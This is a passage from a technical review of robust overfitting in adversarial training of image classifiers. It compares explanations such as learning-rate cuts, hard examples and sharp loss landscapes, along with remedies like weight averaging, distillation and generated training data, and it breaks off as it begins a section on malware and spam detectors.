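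Choosing the epoch by its test error also tends to make the reported error too low, because it selects the lowest of many noisy measurements. The effect is small when the curve is smooth. Rice and colleagues chose an epoch using 1,000 held-out images, and its test error was within 0.2 points of the best epoch's. With extra unlabelled images, the robust test error varied by almost 10 points between epochs even after training had converged, so the lowest figure, 40.2%, may understate the error by more. Pan and Yao choose the epoch on held-out images for every method.

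### Results since 2020

Later results have surpassed the figures from 2018 and 2020, particularly since researchers began adding large amounts of generated training data, but robust accuracy is still commonly higher on training images than on test images. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 networks on seven data sets. For a small residual network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 25.0 points higher on training images than on test images with plain adversarial training, and 16.1 points higher with TRADES. Both gaps are much smaller than the 53 points Schmidt and colleagues found, but the networks and training schedules differ, so the comparison does not measure progress.

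A method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on altered and unaltered images had the smallest gap among the adversarial methods, 8.4 points. Its robust test accuracy was higher than that of plain adversarial training (54.1% against 49.5%), but its accuracy on unaltered images was nearly ten points lower, at 74.0%.

Some recent methods nearly eliminate the late decline. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that ReBAT, one of the strongest of these methods on CIFAR-10, had a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 50.72% at its best epoch and 50.70% at the end of training. The network still failed on almost half of the test images under attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports similar stability for a method in which the simulated evader has its own objective instead of maximizing the learner's training loss.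 This method did about as well as its competitors at its best epoch, and its advantage was that it kept that performance until the end.

Averaging the weights during training also helps. In Pan and Yao's comparison, it raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 50.5%, even though they chose the epoch using held-out images in both cases. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

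### Classes absent from the training data

In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so it can handle classes for which it has no labelled examples. Prompt tuning replaces the fixed words of the phrase with adjustable numbers, and adversarial prompt tuning fits these numbers to images under attack. During this training, the robust loss rose steadily on images from new classes, even though it stayed level or fell on test images from the training classes.

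The comparison covers 11 data sets, with 16 training images per class and an adversary who may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. A robust version of CLIP with hand-written prompts averaged 14.6% robust accuracy on the training classes and 16.1% on new classes. A standard adversarial prompt tuning method averaged 27.4% and 11.0%. The contrast was greatest on a set of satellite images, where the tuned prompts reached 54.8% on the training classes and 5.3% on the new ones, compared with 23.5% and 22.4% for the hand-written prompts.

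Chen, Zhuang and colleagues attribute the loss to features that separate the training classes under attack but have no stable connection with what the images show. They illustrate this with two artificial features, one of which separates the classes by twice the distance of the other, so training relies mostly on that one. In the new classes, that feature is reversed, and robust accuracy drops to zero. Their remedy trains additional prompts to pick up such features and keeps the main prompt from relying on them. It raised robust accuracy on new classes to 15.7%, close to that of the hand-written phrases, and kept 27.5% on the training classes.

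The new classes do not come from the training distribution, so this decline is not robust overfitting in Rice and colleagues' sense, and the generalization bounds do not apply, however large the sample. Early stopping with held-out images from the training classes would not help either, because the robust loss on those classes does not reflect the decline.

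## Experiments on the causes of robust overfitting

On CIFAR-10, robust test error starts to rise soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Wang, Li and colleagues base their explanation of robust overfitting on this timing in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023). They describe adversarial training as a game between gradient descent on the network's parameters and PGD on the training images, and argue that the cut makes gradient descent too strong for PGD.

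### A learner too strong for its simulated evader

The argument relies on a distinction between robust and non-robust features, where a feature is any property of an image that helps to predict its label. A robust feature still helps after the worst permitted alteration, while the evader can cancel or reverse a non-robust one. For example, to make the model classify a picture of a dog as a cat, PGD adds non-robust cat features to the picture.

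At a high learning rate, the updates are too coarse for the network to fit such altered images one by one. It correctly classifies only those it can recognize by their robust features, and its robust accuracy levels off. After the cut, the updates are fine enough to draw boundaries around individual training images. The network then learns to label the altered dog as a dog, and so associates some of the picture's cat features with dogs. This association does not hold on fresh data, and the evader can exploit it by adding more cat features to a new picture of a cat, which makes the network mistake it for a dog. These features are easy to find when the picture already shows a cat.

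Wang and colleagues tested this by training a small residual network on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 epochs. Robust overfitting never appeared at a constant learning rate of 0.1, but it began immediately when they cut the rate, at each of the several epochs they tried. When they divided the rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20, larger cuts produced more overfitting. Gradual schedules did not prevent it, as Rice and colleagues had already found.

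To check for memorization, Wang and colleagues collected altered training images that fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested later versions of the network on them. Without a learning-rate cut, the later versions classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly. With a cut, they classified most of the images correctly, but robust accuracy on test images did not improve. In another test, Wang and colleagues added weak non-robust features to the training images and trained for ten more epochs. Robust test accuracy fell more when these features were stronger, and the effect was much larger with a cut than without one.

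More specifically, the shortcut implies that if the network mistook many training dogs for cats before the cut, it should mistake more test cats for dogs afterwards. Across pairs of classes, the correlation between these two quantities rose steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one. However, robustness did not decline in the run without a cut, so the comparison does not show whether a decline with another cause would produce the same pattern.

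Overfitting also depends on the strength of the simulated evader. As the limit on its changes to each pixel value rose from 0 to 20/255, overfitting increased until about 10/255 and then decreased. Wang and colleagues propose that a weak evader creates few non-robust features for the network to memorize, while a very strong one creates alterations that the network cannot fit even at a low learning rate.

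### Balance without equilibrium

Wang and colleagues call the game balanced when robust accuracy stays level during training. This plateau is not a Nash equilibrium, because the learner could still do better. Its loss on the training images drops as soon as the learning rate does. By epoch 1,000, the network trained with rate cuts classified 94.67% of the training images correctly under attack. In the game they call imbalanced, the learner therefore came much closer to solving the sample game than the network on the plateau, but it did worse on fresh images.

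Neither state is a proven equilibrium, because none of the experiments in this section measures how much a player could gain by deviating. They record accuracy under attacks that may miss the worst alteration, and they don't search for the best network.

### Restoring the balance

If this account is right, weakening the learner or strengthening the simulated evader after the learning rate is cut should reduce robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues' method, ReBAT, makes the cuts much smaller and penalizes disagreement between the network and a running average of its weights. Under AutoAttack, ReBAT's robust accuracy was 51.13% at the best epoch and 51.22% after 200 epochs, while that of plain adversarial training fell from 47.51% to 42.31%. On a wider network, ReBAT's accuracy was 54.78% at the best epoch and 54.80% after 200, while that of plain training fell from 51.94% to 45.87%.

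They also ran the method for 500 epochs with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. Robust accuracy rose from 50.22% after 200 epochs to 51.32% after 500. Over the same interval, weight averaging with CutMix improved only from 49.59% to 49.70%.

Most of ReBAT's advantage comes from making smaller cuts to the learning rate. With weight averaging and no penalty, changing the decay factor from 10 to 1.5 raised the final robust accuracy from 43.83% to 50.58%. Adding the penalty raised it by only another 0.64 points. ReBAT also fits the training data less closely. After 200 epochs, its robust training accuracy was about 65%, compared with over 80% for plain adversarial training. Its robust generalization gap was about 9 points, compared with 35 for plain adversarial training.

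Raising the simulated attacker's perturbation limit from 8/255 to 16/255 after the learning-rate cut reduced the decline in robust accuracy from 6.06 points to 1.05, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images at the best epoch from 83.5% to 69.5%. Both runs used weight averaging.

### Hard examples and labels that are too certain

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that robust overfitting begins when the network memorizes noisy labels. A training label normally assigns probability 1 to one class, but some images lie so close to the boundary between classes that an altered version is ambiguous, and the network should not be certain about it. Dong and colleagues regard the labels of these images as noisy even when they are correct for the original images.

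Networks have enough capacity to memorize adversarially perturbed training images. Dong and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, and a network trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy. Plain adversarial training failed on random labels because its gradients change abruptly when the best attack changes. It succeeded when training started on clean images and shifted gradually to perturbed ones. Networks trained on random labels sometimes had lower norm-based complexity than networks trained on true labels, so the spectral norms in generalization bounds do not reliably indicate which network will be robust on new data.

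The evidence that hard examples cause overfitting is less direct. Robust overfitting does not occur when the evader's limit is small, as one would expect if large alterations make the labels unsuitable. Two networks with different random starting weights also largely agreed on which training images were hard. The Kendall rank correlation between their orderings was 0.85, which means that they put about 92% of all pairs of images in the same order.

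In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust test accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, whereas removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. Removing the hardest images also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.5 points.

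The hard images are useful for ordinary learning. A network trained without an adversary on only the 10,000 hardest images had an accuracy of 77.6%, almost the same as one trained on the 10,000 easiest. With adversarial training, the network trained on the hardest images had a robust accuracy of 8.7%, worse than random guessing among ten classes, while the one trained on the easiest had 39.6%.

Lee and colleagues also trained with and without the 5,000 hardest images. With them, the network could reach 100% robust accuracy on these images, and without them it got almost none right. The second figure is partly due to selection, since they chose the images because networks tend to get them wrong. Their stronger result is that giving these images random labels hardly changed robust test accuracy, while doing the same to the 5,000 easiest images steadily lowered it. The correct labels of the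 hardest images therefore contribute very little to robustness on fresh data.

### Examples with small losses

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Robust overfitting remained when they removed large-loss training images from epoch 100 onwards, but disappeared when they removed small-loss images from the start of training. They concluded that small-loss examples, on which the attack has become too weak, cause it.

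The two findings may concern many of the same images. Most of the effect came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate was cut. An image that was hard at epoch 90 has a small loss at epoch 150 if the network has memorized it in between. Removing an image once its loss is small also keeps the network from becoming more certain about it, much like early stopping for that image alone. The experiment therefore does not show that easy images are harmful, and Lee and colleagues' result from removing easy images suggests that they are not.

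Yu and colleagues proposed keeping all the images and raising the small losses. One version multiplies each small loss until it reaches a fixed threshold. Robust accuracy under PGD then barely declined, from 56.90% at the best epoch to 56.87% at the end. Under AutoAttack, however, the same network scored only 28.12% and 26.93%, far below plain adversarial training, so a network can avoid the decline under PGD without being robust. Another version changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the small losses, and it scored 50.70% and 50.32% under AutoAttack.

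### Sharp loss landscapes

Another explanation, also based on changes to the weights, concerns the shape of the loss. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, moved a trained network's weights in random directions and measured how fast the robust training loss rose. They recomputed the attack at each new position, because attacks on the original network underestimate the loss of the changed one. The loss was flat around the weights until the best epoch, 103, then became sharper as the robust generalization gap widened. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found the same change using measures that do not depend on the scale of the weights.

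Theory gives a reason to expect a connection. The bound that Jin and colleagues restate is smaller for networks that tolerate noise in their weights, and networks with a flat loss tolerate such noise well.

Wu and colleagues turned the observation into a training method. At each step, they find the adversarial changes to the images, then a small change to the weights that raises the average loss on the batch, and they train the network to do well under both. In the game, the learner faces an additional opponent who makes one move against all the examples at once. No real evader can change a detector's weights, so this opponent serves only to regularize training. On CIFAR-10, the method raised robust test accuracy under PGD at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7%. On SVHN, it raised final accuracy from 44.5% to 55.9%, although accuracy still fell 3.3 points from its peak.

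Flatness alone does not make a network robust, and it tracks the gap between training and test accuracy better than it tracks robustness on fresh data. Among the methods that Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping had the flattest loss and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust test accuracy, because the network classified only about 60% of its training images correctly under attack. They also tried changing the weights randomly during training. The random changes had to be about 200 times as large as the adversarial ones to make the loss similarly flat, and at that size they lowered robust test accuracy.

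### When memorization is harmless

Overfitting is benign if a model memorizes training examples and still does well on fresh ones. A linear model from Lee and colleagues can show how an evader makes benign overfitting harmful. Ordinary examples have a robust feature whose mean is $\eta$ times the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. Hard examples instead have another feature that predicts the label just as well in training but is zero on fresh ordinary examples. From $m$ ordinary and $n$ hard examples, the learner weights these two features in the ratio $m:n$ and gives no weight to the non-robust features.

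Without an evader, the second weight does no harm on ordinary examples, because the feature it multiplies is zero. An evader who can change every feature by $\varepsilon$ can make use of it. Robust accuracy on fresh ordinary examples is then

$$\Phi\Big(\eta-\varepsilon\big(1+\tfrac nm\big)\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $\eta=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$, it falls from 84% without hard examples to 77% with one hard example for every four ordinary ones. Accuracy without an attack stays at 98%.

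Lee and colleagues state a theorem with a similar conclusion, but their formula leaves the memorized feature unchanged at test time. The decline in the theorem comes only from a constant term in the classifier, which would be zero for two symmetric classes.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* follows the training of a two-layer network step by step. Each artificial image consists of patches, one with a signal and the others with noise. The network can learn the signal in most images but cannot represent it in a few. If every training image has a learnable signal, the network's response to the noise patches stays at its initial level even after long training, and its robust test error tends to zero. If the training set contains even a few images with unlearnable signals, the network eventually fits at least one of them by memorizing its noise. Its robust error on fresh images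 with learnable signals is then at least about 1/2.

The theorem needs a dimension of at least the order of the squared sample size. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that would be about 2.5 billion, but each image has only 3,072 dimensions. In the theorem, the simulated evader may also alter only the signal patch, while the evader at test time may alter everything, including directions that match the memorized noise. The theorem therefore does not describe a learner who trains against the same attacks it will later face.

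Some real images behave like the unlearnable ones. The same paper reports that 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images fooled all 60 networks of one small architecture, each at its best epoch. The networks were trained with six methods, using ten random starts for each. For a much wider architecture, the number was 1,559, so most of these images are too difficult for the small network and not simply mislabelled. Replacing up to 20% of the learnable images in a training set with unlearnable ones increased overfitting, and the increase grew with the share replaced.

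The number of unlearnable images does not predict overfitting across architectures, however. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, plain adversarial training lost 5.2 points after the best epoch on a small network and 6.1 points on a wide one, although the wide network should have less than a third as many such images.

### Weight averaging, smoothing and distillation

Several remedies keep the network from becoming too certain, either directly or through its weights. Temporal ensembling, which Dong and colleagues propose, penalizes predictions that depart from a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. Distillation trains the network to match the probabilities that another network, the teacher, assigns to the classes. Wang and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a small residual network:

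| Method | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, epoch 200 | Accuracy on unaltered images, epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.51% | 42.31% | 84.67% |
| Weight averaging | 49.89% | 43.83% | 84.94% |
| Weight averaging with distillation | 49.82% | 49.37% | 84.48% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.12% | 49.09% | 82.59% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.09% | 49.85% | 80.62% |
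| Weight perturbation for small losses | 50.70% | 50.32% | not given |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% | 81.91% |

Averaging the weights raised the peak by more than two points but did not prevent the decline, because the average eventually consists of overfitted networks. Adding distillation almost removed the decline. Ordinary label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to the others for every image, is less effective. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, it left a decline of 4.6 points under AutoAttack. Lee and colleagues instead smooth each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, because smoothing the labels of easy images lowers robustness.

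Training can also smooth the loss as a function of the input. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) replaces the training loss with an upper bound that penalizes changes in the network's outputs under attack. This improved networks trained with fast single-step attacks, and You and Lee attribute the improvement to a smoother loss. They mainly address the weakness of single-step attacks, including catastrophic overfitting, so the result provides little evidence about robust overfitting under PGD.

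The choice of teacher can determine whether distillation helps. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* compares two teachers across five distillation methods. On the unlearnable images, one teacher's predictions had an average entropy of 0.059, which is close to certainty, and the other's had an average entropy of 1.882 (the maximum for ten classes is 2.303). Students of the low-entropy teacher lost an average of 7.23 points of robust test accuracy after their peak and ended at 40.68% under AutoAttack. Students of the high-entropy teacher lost 0.53 points and ended at 50.59%. Across a larger collection of teachers, the more robust ones tended to produce less robust students.

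### Which experiments separate the accounts

These accounts mostly agree on what happens after the learning rate is cut: the network fits images that it could not fit before, the losses on those images become small, and the loss landscape becomes sharper. Lee and colleagues observed the change in fit directly. At the cut, robust accuracy started to rise on hard training images and fall on test images, while accuracy on easy training images hardly changed.

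Results from combining remedies also suggest that the causes overlap. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that adding temporal ensembling to Yu and colleagues' weight perturbation did not improve robustness further. If the two methods removed separate causes, one would expect their benefits to add up at least partly.

If unsuitable labels were the whole explanation, overfitting should keep getting worse as the evader's limit grows, because more altered images become ambiguous. Yu and colleagues found this pattern, but they tested limits only up to 10/255. Wang and colleagues found that overfitting falls beyond 10/255, which supports the view that overfitting also requires the learner to be able to fit the altered images. An account based on memorization can explain this result if it adds the same condition.

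The comparison of teachers shows that the ability to memorize is not enough to cause robust overfitting. Students fitted the training data closely and overfitted when the teacher was certain about the unlearnable images, but the same distillation methods produced almost no decline when the teacher was uncertain. The teachers also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this certainty, but the result is hard to explain by the balance between gradient descent and PGD alone.

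Evidence on which images to remove is inconsistent. Yu and colleagues found that overfitting remained after they removed large-loss images. Dong and colleagues had two networks select likely clean examples for each other, normally those with small losses, and the decline in accuracy under AutoAttack shrank from 5.9 points to 1.1. The experiments differ in the timing and the rule for removal, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

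The accounts conflict most clearly over the learning rate. In the theorem about unlearnable images, the time until the network memorizes noise is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the rate should delay overfitting. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, cutting the rate triggers overfitting, while training for 1,000 epochs at a high rate does not. The theorem assumes that every update uses the whole training set, whereas real training uses small random batches. The noise from these batches may prevent memorization at a high learning rate. An experiment that varied the learning rate, the batch size and the share of unlearnable images together could test this.

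## Experiments that add real or generated training data

If the robust generalization gap comes from a shortage of examples, robust test accuracy should rise as the training set grows, even if training is otherwise unchanged. Researchers have tested this by removing images from standard data sets and by adding real or generated images to them.

### Training on part of a data set

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on nested random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset size and attack strength, they recorded the best test accuracy among networks of different sizes trained against different attacks, to measure the limits set by the data rather than by one network. On all three data sets, reaching a given accuracy under attack required far more images than reaching it without an attack. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show accuracy levelling off as the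 sample grew. Accuracy without an attack reached its maximum at a much smaller sample size than accuracy under attack.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, ran a similar experiment with a measure of robustness that does not depend on finding a good attack. They used networks whose output changes by no more than the input does, measured in Euclidean length. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than $\sqrt2$ times the evader's budget, no permitted change can alter the network's prediction. The share of test images that meet this condition is the certified robust accuracy, which is never higher than the true robust accuracy. The budget was a Euclidean length of 36/255. Each time they halved the training set, they doubled the number of epochs to keep the amount of training computation the same.

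On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy. More data made almost no difference for small samples of CIFAR-100, where accuracy was close to chance, and the gains shrank on MNIST as accuracy neared its maximum. Training longer on the same images helped much less than adding images.

Network size did not limit certified robust accuracy. A fully connected network trained without random crops and similar changes to the images fitted nearly all of CIFAR-10's training set with a certified margin of 1, about seven times the usual budget, but did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert also built an architecture that reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending only on the training loss.

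### Evidence that only an ordinary classifier can use

Part of the difference between ordinary and robust learning comes from faint patterns in the images. Prach and Lampert ranked the 3,072 directions in which CIFAR-10 images can vary, from most variation to least. Removing the first 512 leaves only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on this remainder classified about 85% of test images correctly. A robust classifier cannot rely on such faint patterns, because a small change to the image can overwrite them.

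The 16 strongest directions carry about 72% of the variation. An ordinary network can use them to fit 99% of the training images, but it then classifies only 43% of test images correctly. When Prach and Lampert removed only the next 496 directions, ordinary test accuracy was still 86%, while robust test accuracy was 35%.

They also prove that the number of examples needed for robustness can grow exponentially with the number of features. Their construction is much like Li and colleagues' grid. Each corner of a high-dimensional cube has an arbitrary label, and a tiny additional coordinate reveals that label unless the evader sets the coordinate to zero. With $n$ examples and at least $64n$ corners, the learner has seen at most one corner in 64 and must guess the labels of the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%.

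### Half a million extra photographs

In 2019, Carmon and colleagues took extra training data from 80 Million Tiny Images, the much larger collection of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part. Most images in that collection don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognize the ten classes and an eleventh for everything else. They kept 50,000 images for each of the ten classes, excluding any close to a test image. A network trained without an adversary on the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 images then predicted labels, called pseudo-labels, for the new images. Finally, they trained a new network with TRADES on all 550,000 images.

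This network classified 62.5% of test images correctly under the strongest attack tried, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. The extra images did not make the network robust without a simulated evader in training. Ordinary training on the same 550,000 images gave 96.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

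SVHN allowed a cleaner test because its extra images have true labels. With an evader limited to 4/255, a network trained on the 73,000 core images had a robust accuracy of 75.3%. Adding 531,000 images raised this to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels. Almost all the benefit therefore came from the images rather than their true labels, in line with Carmon and colleagues' theorem for Gaussian data. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on 8,000 labelled images and the 500,000 unlabelled ones beat a network trained on all 50,000 labelled images alone.

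Returns diminished quickly, with the first 100,000 extra images producing about half the gain of all 500,000. Carmon and colleagues caution, however, that they could not tune training equally well for every amount of extra data.

### Images from a generator

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* that generated images could replace it. They used generators trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and pseudo-labeled the generated images with an ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000. The best generator was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears.

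Adding one million generated images raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 60.7% for a network with 36 million parameters, and from 57.1% to 63.6% for one with 267 million. With 100 million generated images and longer training, the larger network reached 66.1%. The same architecture had reached 65.9% with extra real photographs.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model and varied the number of generated images while holding the length of training fixed. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the smaller network:

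| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting had almost disappeared at 200,000 generated images, but the best accuracy continued to rise with more images, so they did more than prevent the late decline. Robust training accuracy fell as the number of images grew. Wang and colleagues reported a final gap of nearly 60 points between robust training and test accuracy without generated images, but a test accuracy of 46.5% under the same PGD attack allows a gap of at most 53.5 points.

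The results in the table level off partly because the training length was fixed. Each run processed 20 million images, counting repeats, and 70% of them were generated. A run could use at most 14 million different generated images, so most of the 50 million never appeared. When Wang and colleagues trained six times as long on 20 million generated images, with larger batches, the same network reached 67.3%.

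Gains were much smaller on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues added five million generated images and raised a large network's robust accuracy from 44.4% to 45.3% against an adversary limited to perturbations of at most 4/255. A smaller network improved only from 42.6% to 42.8%. They attribute the difference to capacity, arguing that a small network cannot fit both the real images and the flaws in the generated ones.

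### New information or regularization

A generator trained on the sample contains no information about the data distribution beyond what is in the sample and the assumptions in its design. In the Gaussian model, training on its output does not help. If the learner estimates the class mean from $n$ examples, draws unlimited artificial examples around that estimate and averages them, it gets back the original estimate, and so the same classifier. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound also covers this procedure, because it applies to every algorithm whose input is $n$ examples.

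On CIFAR-10, the generator, the labeller and the final network together form one learning algorithm whose input is 50,000 labelled images. Wang and colleagues' best network, with 267 million parameters and 50 million generated images, reached 70.7% robust accuracy. The original sample was therefore large enough for at least that accuracy, given a generator with suitable assumptions about images. Much of the gap in earlier experiments came from how adversarial training used the sample, not just from its size.

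In this sense, generated images are a form of regularization, but a more effective one than the usual changes to training images. When Wang and colleagues added Cutout, CutMix and three similar methods to training with a million generated images, none improved robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues offer an explanation based on each artificial image's nearest neighbour in a network's feature space. For blends of two training images, the neighbour was a training image 90% of the time and a test image 4% of the time. For the diffusion model's images, it was a training image about 29% of the time, a test image equally often, and otherwise another generated image, so the model had evidently not just copied its training set.

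Even crude generated images can help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million very blurry images from it. Training on a mix of these and real images raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points, a little over twice the standard deviation between training runs.

Generated data helps more when the generator has learned from images outside the original training set. TinyImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each, all taken from the much larger ImageNet. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with a million images from a generator that had seen only TinyImageNet reached 23.4% robust accuracy, compared with 21.6% for an earlier network trained without generated data. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, the same network reached 31.3% using the same number of images and training length, though generated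 images made up a larger share of each batch.

A generator also changes the game that the learner solves. Let $R_G$ be the robust risk on the generator's distribution and $\hat R_G$ the average robust loss on the generated sample. For a learner who trains only on generated images,

$$R(h)-\hat R_G(h)=\big[R_G(h)-\hat R_G(h)\big]+\big[R(h)-R_G(h)\big].$$

More generated images shrink the first difference but not the second. Gowal and colleagues measured the second by testing networks on both fresh generated images and real ones. A network trained with a million images from the diffusion model was 58.4% accurate on real test images under attack, and its accuracy on fresh generated images differed by 5.7 points. A network trained with a million images from BigGAN, an older generator whose images vary less, was 43.3% accurate on real images under attack and 51.6 points better on fresh BigGAN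 images. The second network had learned to solve the population game for BigGAN's distribution rather than for the distribution of real images.

### Scaling laws and the remaining gap

The highest robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 in these experiments rose steadily between 2019 and 2024, against an adversary that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The scores in the row for Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) come from Wang and colleagues.

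| Study | Extra images | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network from 2020 | None | 57.1% | 85.3% | 28.2 |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 real | 62.5% (PGD) | 89.7% | 27.2 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million generated | 64.2% | 88.5% | 24.3 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 66.1% | 88.7% | 22.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 70.7% | 93.3% | 22.6 |
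| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024 | 500 million generated | 73.7% | 93.7% | 20.0 |

The last result comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Of the 500 million images, 300 million were distinct. The researchers had first trained more than 200 combinations of network and data set and fitted a formula for the test loss,

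$$L=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.23}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generated images match real ones. In these runs the network saw almost every image only once, so its loss on each new image was already a loss on fresh data from the generator.

Because the exponent is only 0.23, halving the second term takes about 20 times as many images. A separately fitted formula converts losses into robust accuracy. For the record network and the best generator, the two formulas together give 73.7%, which is about 26 points short of perfect. About 6 of those points come from the generator's imperfections, 6 from the limited number of images and 4 from the size of the network. The other 10 would remain even with unlimited perfect images and an unlimited network. An unlimited network trained on unlimited images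 from this generator would therefore reach only about 84%. This breakdown is only a rough guide, because no experiment came near these limits.

Bartoldson and colleagues compared the predicted ceiling of 90% with human performance. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. Based on these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the labelled class. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%. The team estimates that reaching the human level with their methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

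The human results don't establish their conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark. Yang and colleagues' distance measurements showed that the perturbation sets of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels do not overlap. If this also holds for new images, an altered image still determines the original label, even when people can no longer recognize the image.

Robustness may scale differently for other kinds of data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger language models, unlike larger CIFAR-10 image classifiers, are not consistently more robust.

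### Comparison with the square-root prediction

In the Gaussian model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. Testing this on images would require data sets that differ only in their number of features. Xiong and colleagues point out that such properties are hard to vary separately, since removing features also leaves less information for telling the classes apart. Across existing data sets, the number of features clearly isn't the main influence on robustness. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images and 3,072 features each, but Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and 35.7% on CIFAR-100, using the same network and a million generated images for each.

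Prach and Lampert's architecture had an ordinary accuracy of 93.2% and a certified robust accuracy of 61.7%. As a crude estimate, if every doubling of the data continued to add 5 points, closing this gap would take 6.3 doublings, or about 79 times as many images. That factor is fairly close to the square root of 3,072, which is 55. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the gains must shrink as the gap closes and the theoretical bound contains unknown constants. The bound also concerns an evader who can change every feature by a fixed amount, whereas Prach and Lampert limited the total length of the change.

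Robust accuracy rises more gradually with sample size on CIFAR-10 than in the Gaussian model. With 10,000 features and the noise and perturbation budget from the earlier table, the averaged classifier's robust accuracy in the Gaussian model is about 8% with four examples, 67% with eight and 99% with 16. Quadrupling the training set on CIFAR-10 adds about 10 points, perhaps because real images combine many patterns that become learnable at different sample sizes.

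Scaling results with generated images cannot test the prediction, because the sample size in the theorem is the number of independent draws from the data distribution. Every generated image in the CIFAR-10 experiments depends on the same 50,000 original images. The scaling exponent of 0.23 therefore describes how efficiently a network learns from a particular generator and does not show how many real images are needed for robustness.

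## Malware and spam detectors tested on new attacks and later data

In experiments on image benchmarks, the evader is allowed the same changes at test time as in training, and the test images come from the same source as the training images. The owner of a real detector cannot control either condition, because evaders find new ways to alter their files and messages, and both harmful and harmless software change from year to year.

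### Three parts of the shortfall

Suppose the learner trains on a sample from a distribution $D_0$ with perturbation sets $U_0$, and the detector later meets data from $D_1$ and an evader with perturbation sets $U_1$. Let $R(h;D,U)$ be the population robust risk for a given distribution and given perturbation sets, and $\hat R(h;U_0)$ the empirical robust risk in training. Then

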